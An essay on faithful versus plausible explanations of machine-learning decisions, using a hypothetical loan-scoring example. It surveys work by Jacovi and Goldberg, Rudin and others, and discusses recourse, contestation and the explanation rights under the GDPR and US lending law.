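# Faithful explanations for high-stakes decisions, and what developers and lay users need instead

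## What is a faithful explanation, and who asks for one?

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed to reach that decision, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Readers who have only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible, but they usually cannot tell whether it is faithful because they never see the computation.

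Machine-learning models are programs that get their rules from data instead of from a programmer. Lenders use them to score loan applicants, doctors to help with diagnosis, and judges in some countries to estimate how dangerous a defendant would be on bail. Many of these models are black boxes, a term that *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses for models that are proprietary or whose calculations are too complicated for a person to understand. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such systems understandable, and people want different things from it. A refused applicant wants a reason she can follow and perhaps dispute, while the engineer who maintains the scoring model wants to find its faults.

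These wants do not necessarily conflict, although a common claim is that an explanation has to lose accuracy to become readable. A short explanation can misstate what the model did, but it can also just leave out details, which need not make it untrue. Still, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models, warns that the demand for user-friendly interfaces pushes explanations towards plausibility and may make them less faithful.

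### A refused loan

For example, a simple hypothetical loan model starts every applicant at 600 points, and the lender approves anyone who finishes with 600 or more. One applicant gains 40 points for her income, loses 15 for card debt and loses 50 because the model flags her postcode. She finishes at 575, and the lender refuses the loan.

Suppose the lender drafts two notices, one giving her postcode as the reason and the other giving her card debt. The postcode notice fits the scores better. Without the postcode penalty she would have had 625 points and the loan, while without the card-debt penalty she would have had 590 and the lender would still have refused her. Most people would probably find the card-debt notice more reasonable, since debt has an obvious bearing on whether someone can repay and a postcode has much less. Card debt did count against her, but it was a minor factor, and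 the notice that names it lets her believe it decided the outcome.

### Faithful and plausible

Much later work uses the definitions from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process text. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". For the loan model, that process is one line of addition. Nobody can observe the process so directly in a large neural network, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, as the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out.

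An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes a prediction and another writes a sentence to explain it. The developers train the writing component on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce similar sentences. This training doesn't guarantee that the sentences match what the predicting component did.

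They also imagine a display that highlights parts of a text, supposedly to show which parts influenced the model. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this display, because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and doubt it otherwise. Yet the highlights would misdescribe how the model made every prediction. So an explanation can be useful without being faithful, and better decisions by its users don't prove that it is faithful.

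The postcode notice is the reverse case, a faithful explanation that sounds unconvincing. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) gives another example, in which a model predicts that a student is disengaged and the explanation is that the student did well on a problem. That makes no sense as a reason. But if the model did rely on it, the fault is in the model, which may have picked up noise in its training data. A more sensible-sounding explanation would have hidden that fault.

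Experiments show that the plausibility of an explanation is not a reliable guide to its faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of training models to rely on evidence that people consider relevant instead of on shortcuts. Two of the methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. A third could make models more robust when the shortcut changed, even as their explanations became less faithful.

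Researchers disagree about how much plausibility matters. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call deliberately pursuing plausibility an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Pinto and Paquette treat plausibility as necessary for understanding an explanation. That seems too strong, since the loan applicant can understand that the lender took off 50 points for her postcode and still think it absurd. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) take a position in between. They hold that plausibility is important but dispensable, while an accurate account of the model's decision process is crucial in medicine.

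Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation of a complex model is an approximation that loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation "will likely never be found". They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. More recent work, such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), takes the same view.

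An explanation can be formally faithful and still mislead. In their follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector could classify the text itself and encode the result in its choice of words, for example by picking words from the beginning of the text for one class and from the end for another. To test for such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, it reached 69 per cent for one system and 54 per cent for another. As they concede, this does not prove that the predictors used the signal, but it does mean that a reader who takes the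 selected words to be the reason for a classification may be wrong about how the predictor used them.

Whether an explanation is faithful therefore depends largely on how the reader interprets it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that faithfulness always means an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but that the claim is often left unspecified. A list of important features may mean that the decision depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. The postcode notice is true if it means that the refusal depended on the postcode, but false if it means that nothing else counted.

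### Complete and correct

Completeness is how much an explanation covers of what drove the output. The postcode notice is faithful but incomplete, because it accounts for 50 of the 65 points the applicant lost and mentions neither her card debt nor the 40 points she gained for income. A complete explanation would give the starting score, all three adjustments and the cut-off, which for this model fits on one line. For a model with thousands of features, a complete explanation would be too long for any reader to take in. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observed that an explanation can often be completely faithful only if it is the complete description of the model. That statement combines faithfulness with completeness. If the two are treated separately, a short explanation can still be accurate about the part it covers.

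A faithful explanation may still leave out factors that matter a great deal. Shanklin and colleagues construct a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common method of dividing up the score assigns 2 points each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Both did raise the score, but correcting either short history or heavy credit use would lower it by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

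Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was correct. The postcode notice is faithful even if the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment, and the card-debt notice is unfaithful even if she would have defaulted. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that explanations should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and that nobody should score faithfulness against what the model ought to have done. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that high fidelity shows that an explanation captures the model's current decision process, but not whether the model relies on the right evidence. High fidelity also doesn't show whether a lender may legally use postcodes at all.

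The literature does not use these terms consistently. Shanklin and colleagues found both "completeness" and "fidelity" used as synonyms for faithfulness. Research on language model errors also uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe an output that matches what the user supplied. A summary that adds a fact missing from the original article is unfaithful in that sense, regardless of what the model computed to produce it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns against confusing the two senses.

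### What goes into an explanation and what comes out

Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. LIME and SHAP are the usual examples.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains a model's output for one case. It makes many copies of the case with some features removed, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. This produces a short list of features with weights. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, for example, sneezing and headache count in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

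SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a base value, the output one would expect knowing none of the features. It reveals the features one at a time, averages the change each one makes over every possible order, and returns one number per feature. The base value and these numbers add up exactly to the model's output:

output = base value + share of feature 1 + … + share of feature M

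When a model only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and the inputs are independent, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For the loan, if the average applicant also gains 40 points for income and loses nothing for debt or postcode, the base value is 640 and income's share is zero instead of +40. The total is still 575. Both sets of numbers are accurate, but they have different starting points.

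A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a case's inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have produced a different result with everything else held constant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The 575-point applicant has at least two counterfactuals: an unflagged postcode, or an income worth 25 more points.

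A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave its answer. It may name the important words, offer a counterfactual, or show which parts of the input to black out. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tests these three forms. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the process that generates the answer also generates the explanation, without access to information about itself.

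An interpretable model, such as the loan score, takes in the same data as any other model, but its calculation is simple enough to read as the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use such models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. Even with a readable loan score, somebody has to choose what to tell the applicant, and the lender can still send the card-debt notice. Pinto and Paquette argue more generally that an explanation always stands between a model and its user, however simple the model.

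### The people who ask

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying for whom. They distinguished six roles. Five are the people who build a system, those who enter data into it, those who use it to make decisions, those affected by the decisions and those who examine the system afterwards. The sixth, which is easy to forget, is the people whose personal data trained the model and who may not know it exists. For explanations of single decisions, five overlapping groups matter most.

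| Who asks | What they ask | What they might ask about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker, such as a lender, doctor or judge | Should I act on this output in this case? | Is there something about her that the score misses? |
| Decision subject, the person whom the decision is about | Why did I get this result, was it wrong, and what could change it? | Is my postcode on file correct? |
| Auditor, such as a regulator or ombudsman | Does the system keep to the rules across many cases? | Who lives in the flagged postcodes? |
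| Developer, including data scientists | What does the model rely on, and is it a fault I can fix? | Why does this flag cost 50 points? |
| Lay user, with no training in machine learning or in the field of the decision | What does this mean, and what can I do with it? | What is a flagged postcode? |

The decision subject's three questions follow the aims that Wachter and colleagues set out, and they can need different answers. Someone who wants to contest the refusal needs grounds for saying it was wrong, while someone who accepts it and wants a loan next year needs recourse, the steps that would lead to a different decision.

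One person often fills several of these roles. A driver who follows a route from a phone app enters the data, makes the decision and lives with the result, and is usually a lay user as well. In a bail hearing, the judge may both consult the system and make the decision. Tomsett and colleagues note that if the defendant appeals, the defence lawyers become examiners. At a bank, different people may fill the roles, as when an employee tells an applicant about a refusal based on a rule that senior staff wrote. In medicine, it is debatable who decides on a treatment, and the paper lists both the doctor, who chooses among options on the system's advice, and the patient, who has the final say.

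Expertise does not follow these roles neatly either. A data scientist who is refused a loan is a decision subject who understands models. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues observe in *The Who in Explainable AI* that developers tend to design explanations as if for people like themselves, though users seldom share their technical background. A doctor, unlike a lay user, knows medicine but usually has no training in machine learning. When she sees the list of flu symptoms, she can tell whether sneezing is a sensible reason for the diagnosis, but not whether it affected the model's output. If the list is faithful, her training lets her catch a model that relies on the wrong symptom, but if it is not, she may be judging symptoms that had little to do with the prediction.

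## Why should high-stakes decisions need faithful explanations?

The usual argument for faithful explanations is that people act on the explanations they get. A doctor reads why a model predicts a disease, then accepts or overrides the prediction. A refused loan applicant rearranges her finances, and an auditor decides whether to accuse a lender of discrimination. All of them assume that the stated reason actually produced the output. If it didn't, they act on the wrong information, and when the decision concerns a loan, a diagnosis or a prison term, the mistake can be hard or impossible to undo.

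If the lender sends the card-debt notice to the applicant with 575 points, she will probably pay off the card, which might take a year. If she then reapplies with everything else unchanged, she will score 590 and the lender will refuse her again. With the postcode notice, she could have checked whether the lender had her address right, asked why it used postcodes, or gone to another lender. These steps might not have got her the loan either, but she would not have spent a year on the wrong problem.

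### Doctors, students and auditors

In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju make the same argument for medicine. They imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. Its explanation attributes the prediction to white blood cell count and serotonin levels, and because these sound medically relevant, the physician accepts the prediction without scrutiny. But the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the day of the week of the appointment. The false explanation may do more harm than no explanation, since a physician given only the prediction might have looked further.

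The paper concludes that explanations in healthcare, finance and law should always be faithful, even if that makes them look strange. A strange but faithful explanation is especially useful when the model's output conflicts with the clinician's judgment.

In education, by contrast, the paper ranks plausibility above faithfulness. Its example is a student who asks a language model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer or computed it in a way that no person would, and an account of that process would not help her learn. She needs to see that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The paper also ranks plausibility above faithfulness for storytelling and other creative work.

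But the student, unlike the physician, wants to know why 5! is 120, not why the model answered 120. Rudin distinguishes explanations of how a model works from explanations of how the world works, and the multiplication is a true explanation of the second kind. A convincing but wrong derivation would also mislead her. If the same model failed her on an exam and she asked why, she would need a faithful explanation of how it graded her. So the need for faithfulness depends less on the sector than on whether the person is asking about the model.

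Rudin's example for auditors is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's scores with a simpler model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified. ProPublica's model was linear, but COMPAS seems not to be. Race also correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a simple model can use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS may have computed without it.

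COMPAS could still be unfair, since a model that never receives a person's race can disadvantage a group through criminal history. But that fault needs a different remedy from using race as an input, because an order to remove race would change nothing if the model never received it.

### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Many post-hoc methods do what ProPublica did and build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If an imitation matched the black box in every case, the institution could use this readable version instead. Any other imitation must misdescribe the black box for some people. Rudin gives the example of an imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time and so is wrong in a tenth of cases. Since nobody can tell which cases those are, she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation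 nor the black box.

The rule "refuse everyone with a flagged postcode" is an obvious imitation of the loan model. It gives the right result for the 575-point applicant, but it wrongly predicts a refusal for a neighbour who gains 70 points for income, has no card debt, and gets the loan with a score of 620.

Agreement on results is also a weak test of faithfulness. An imitation could match every output of the original model and still use different features. In Rudin's example, a rule predicts someone's arrest "because they are black" when the original model used only age and criminal history. The 90 per cent figure may therefore include cases where the imitation reaches the same result as the original for a different reason. Rudin prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

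Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for the model across many cases, not to every explanation of a black box. The statement that the flagged postcode lowered the applicant's score by 50 points does not imitate the loan model, and it is exactly true. A counterfactual about the applicant concerns a single changed case, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on that case. Such statements are incomplete, which Rudin treats as a separate problem. In her example, an image classifier's map of important regions looks nearly the same whether it explains the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". The map may correctly show which parts of the image the model used, but it does not explain why the model chose one label over the other.

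How much an occasional false explanation matters also depends on who relies on it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a black box, make teams of clinicians and models more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. A doctor who sees hundreds of explanations can benefit in these ways because the good ones can outweigh the bad. A refused applicant gets only one explanation, and if it is false, the accuracy of other people's explanations does not help her. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the people being decided about, although her remedy, using interpretable models instead, would apply to everyone.

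### Is proven accuracy enough?

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, questions whether medicine needs explanations of models. Doctors often prescribe a treatment because trials show that it works, even though they cannot say why. He observes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine" (quoted in *"Just" accuracy?*, 2022). He would likewise judge models by evidence of their accuracy. He argues that when the underlying causes are not understood, preferring explainable but less accurate models can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this position the "Validation View", in contrast to the "Explanation View".

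Even if London is right, his argument doesn't support unfaithful explanations. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism can tell the patient that nobody knows how it works, rather than invent a mechanism. A hospital that followed London would publish the epilepsy model's error rates and give no reasons for its predictions. The physician would at least not have been reassured by blood counts that played no part in the prediction.

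The main reply to London is that decision-makers need to know a model's reasons to judge when to overrule it. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and a model picks the right one for 90 patients out of 100. A doctor who always follows it also gets 90 right. If she overrides it for 15 patients, and it was right about 10 of them and wrong about 5, she gets 85 right. If she overrides it for the same 5 wrong cases and only 2 right ones, she gets 93. Overriding helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and she can't tell from the 90 per cent figure which patients the model got wrong. A faithful explanation might help her identify them, for instance by showing that a prediction rests on the day of the week.

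A faithful explanation can also show what a model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who thinks the score already includes the seriousness of the crime may not factor it in.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, develops this reply by looking at outcomes, as London does. An accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people decide how to use its output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The model was right 86 per cent of the time. Participants without it were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and those who saw its advice only 53.9 per cent, largely because they kept their own answer in 72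 per cent of disagreements. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those given a model with 85 per cent accuracy did worse than those given one with 75 per cent, apparently because they made less effort.

These results show that accuracy alone can fail to improve decisions, but they don't show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman concedes that when researchers added feature attributions or counterfactuals to a model's output, people's decisions improved little or not at all. He suspects that the explanations gave participants no understanding of the model, since those who saw them were no better at predicting its outputs. In a few studies, explanations designed to make answers easy to check did reduce over-reliance. But an explanation can do that without describing how the model reached its answer, so these studies are not direct evidence that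 faithfulness helps.

London also counters in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction compared with statistical methods. A doctor given reasons might use them to override the model more often and end up with 85 right answers instead of 90. Whether explanations would make clinicians more or less accurate is an empirical question. However, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and patients don't benefit from a more accurate system that clinicians don't use.

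Other reasons for explanation do not depend on outcomes. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainability when models help allocate medical resources. Buijsman discusses the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes the ability to present their case and hold someone to account for a mistake. He adds that a person may accept every fact in her file and still object to how the decision-maker reasoned from those facts. She cannot learn what that reasoning was from the data or the model's accuracy rate.

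Buijsman wants institutions to be able to explain their final decisions, which may not require them to explain the model, so he does not conclude that they must give up opaque models. At one health insurer, a model automatically approves claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who decide without its advice. Anyone whose claim the insurer rejects can therefore get the reasons from a person. In a system for diagnosing sepsis, a model suggests hypotheses and further tests, and clinicians base the diagnosis on the test results. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque model produces better final decisions in practice, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

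This means that models need faithful explanations only when their output effectively is the decision. The loan score is an example, because the lender refuses anyone who scores below 600 and its employees can give the applicant no other reason.

### Recourse and contestation

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines recourse as starting from a correct decision. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan, and wants to become someone who would. Contestation instead starts from the possibility that she would have repaid it without changing anything, in which case the lender's decision has to change.

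Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative while contestation is adversarial. A lender loses little by telling an applicant how to qualify next year, but it may lose a good deal by helping her prove that it made a mistake. European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions in some cases.

Recourse and contestation also require different facts. For recourse, the loan applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her income. To contest the decision, she may need to know about features that should not have counted, often ones she cannot change, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote therefore doubt that a single counterfactual can serve both purposes. The applicant's counterfactual about income helps her plan, while the one about her postcode gives her something to dispute.

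Recourse needs faithful explanations, as the wasted year of card payments shows. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that contestation needs more than faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can reveal a fault in the model without showing that the decision was wrong.

### A faulty model and a wrong decision

To separate the two, Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own rules. Suppose a lender wants to lend only to people who will repay. Since it cannot know who will, it lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above some threshold. It does not know that probability either, so it uses a model's estimate, based on the data it has on file. Errors can enter at each step, creating four levels of contestability, with the strongest ground for reversing a decision at the top.

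| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person, who would in fact have repaid | Further evidence about her that outweighs the data used |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from her true data under the lender's own threshold | Errors in her file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly for some case close to hers | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
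| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some case close to hers | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The explanation methods appear only in the table's bottom two rows. They include the familiar methods and Anchors, which finds a set of conditions under which a model's decision nearly always stays the same.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the problem using a decision tree trained on 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved her if she had asked for 38 more. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger request to hurt an applicant's chances, so something seems to be wrong with the tree. But the explanation does not show whether the error is the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382. Faults were also easy to find in this tree,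 because the researchers had let it grow until it overfitted. It was right for 68 per cent of test cases, when approving everyone would have been right for about 70 per cent.

They also prove the point with an artificial example. Each applicant has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, and her true probability of repaying is equal to x. The lender approves anyone above 0.5, but its model gets the probabilities wrong:

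estimate = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan. She receives a counterfactual explanation, which is correct, that with x = 0.26 her estimate would have been 0.52 and she would have got the loan. She might reasonably complain that the lender would approve someone almost identical to her. But neither of them is likely to repay, so the mistake is approving the other person, not refusing her.

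For an applicant with x = 0.6, LIME produces the line 2 − 2x, which is completely faithful because it matches the model exactly near her. The line shows that the model lowers its estimate as x rises, although the true probability rises. Yet the estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above the threshold, so the lender was right to approve her. The lender also decides correctly for every applicant whose x is within 0.1 of hers.

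### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence could justify reversing a decision: wrong data, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never received.

Wrong data is the most straightforward case. A lender may have an old job on file, or the court record of someone with the same name. A lender that stands by its model should change the decision if the correct data would have changed the result. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. For the 575-point applicant, correcting a wrongly flagged postcode would change the result, but removing a card debt she never had would not.

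A faithful explanation can help someone decide which entry in a long file to check first. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1 per cent of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73 per cent.

Disagreement among models, or predictive multiplicity, arises because training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose that 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her. If she should get the loan, 70 are wrong, and if she should not, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her:

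chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can warrant a reversal, but it seems weaker than that. The guaranteed minimum can never exceed 50 per cent, and in this example most of the equally good models support the refusal. The disagreement does show that her result depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the case but less clearly a reason to approve the loan.

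The remaining kind, overruling evidence, consists of facts outside the model's inputs. For example, if a school's software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The argument for considering them is that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the school has no model that takes drafts into account, so the student has to persuade a person that they matter.

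People can contest a decision by citing multiplicity or overruling evidence, neither of which explains how the model reached its output, so contesting a decision does not always require a faithful explanation. But an explanation can help someone recognise which evidence is relevant. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a generally accurate hospital model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual explanation shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can therefore argue that the pattern does not apply to him. If the explanation had wrongly attributed the prediction to his sleep, he would have had no reason to mention his blood disorder.

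Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not to overturn a decision. A lender that learned its model rewarded larger loan requests might well reconsider the refusal, even though the counterfactual could not prove the refusal wrong.

Unlike Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave ethical grounds aside, they also cover discrimination. In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The second fact gives him a complaint however well the model predicts job performance, because the employer should not have let his race affect the result. But the complaint depends on the counterfactual being true of the model, so the explanation has to be faithful.

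Faithfulness is still not sufficient, because the employer could truthfully tell Kenji about the year of experience and leave out his race. Huang and Grote call choosing whichever explanation suits the decision-maker "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Requiring employers to disclose every relevant counterfactual is also difficult. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Two features therefore give three counterfactuals to check, and ten yes-or-no features would give 1,023.

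Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Since most people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge. The answers would at least describe the model's output reliably, if the lender ran the same model that made the decision. The applicant with the card-debt notice would probably first ask what would happen if she paid off the card, and would learn before spending any money that it would not get her the loan.

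## What does the law require an explanation to be true to?

Some laws effectively require faithful explanations, though legislators rarely use the word "faithful". EU data protection law gives people a right to know the procedure a company actually applied to their data, and American lending law gives refused applicants a right to the actual reasons. Other rules require only that an explanation be clear or meaningful, so it is uncertain how closely the explanation must follow the computation.

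The rules also differ in who owes an explanation and to whom. In the EU's AI Act, a provider is the company that supplies a system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it must describe | Must it be true to the computation? | Must it be easy to understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU data protection) | The company behind an automated decision, to the person it is about | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Yes | Yes |
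| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Provider, to deployer | What the system can do, its limits and how to interpret its output | The instructions must be correct and complete | Yes, for the deployer |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Deployer, to the affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Yes |
| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) (EU) | Lender, to the consumer | The credit assessment, including its logic and effects | Not expressly | Yes |
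| Regulation B, section 1002.9 (US lending) | Lender, to the applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | Yes | The reasons must be specific |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support (US) | Software maker, to the health professional | The basis of a recommendation | Not expressly | Yes, enough for an independent review |

### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its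 non-binding introduction (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*).

It was also unclear who had to provide the information. Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so the agency could claim that it had made no decision, while the lender might not know how the agency calculated the score. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) resolved this in a case about the German agency SCHUFA by holding that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it. The judgment did not settle how much information people could demand, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

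The leading judgment on that question is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But according to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit, so the agency did not seem to be explaining the assessment that led to the refusal.

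The CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to obtain a specific result. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain how it reached the real one. The court chose this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech version refers to a procedure and the Polish version to principles. The Dutch version's word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful", and the court treated the different meanings as complementary.

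The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The court held that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process. A model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. The lender with the 575-point applicant therefore probably could not rely on the card-debt notice, which is easy to read but misrepresents what decided her case. If the model were a neural network, the lender also could not just send her the network's weights, even though they would be accurate.

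For profiling such as credit scoring, the court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. But the court did not specify which changes a company has to mention. The lender could tell the applicant how much more income she needed and leave out the postcode flag, the kind of selective explanation that Huang and Grote call explanation hacking. Such an explanation would probably fall short, because the judgment also requires that she can understand which of her personal data the company used. The CJEU's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

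Some national courts had previously accepted much less. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. These weights can mislead people about their own cases. In his example, a model gives income half the weight overall, but credit history decides one application. Aggregate weights alone probably cannot explain how a company used one person's data to reach a specific result.

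### Who can check the explanation

The Vienna court worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could check them, which would make the right worthless. The expert it appointed thought the agency should give CK the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought CK should get a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. She could recalculate her score with the formula and her own values, and the list would help her see whether the agency really used that formula.

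The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can determine that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU required companies to explain what they actually did, but it did not require them to give people the means to verify the explanation. It noted that a separate part of Article 15 lets people check their personal data. The loan applicant could use that right to find a wrong address on file, but not to learn what the model did with her address.

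Authorities and courts are better placed than the applicant to check an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Member states cannot make a general rule, as Austria had, that excludes trade secrets from the right of access. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. An authority with access to the loan model could remove the postcode flag and see whether the score rises by 50 points, a test the applicant has no clear right to run herself.

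### What the AI Act and the credit directive add

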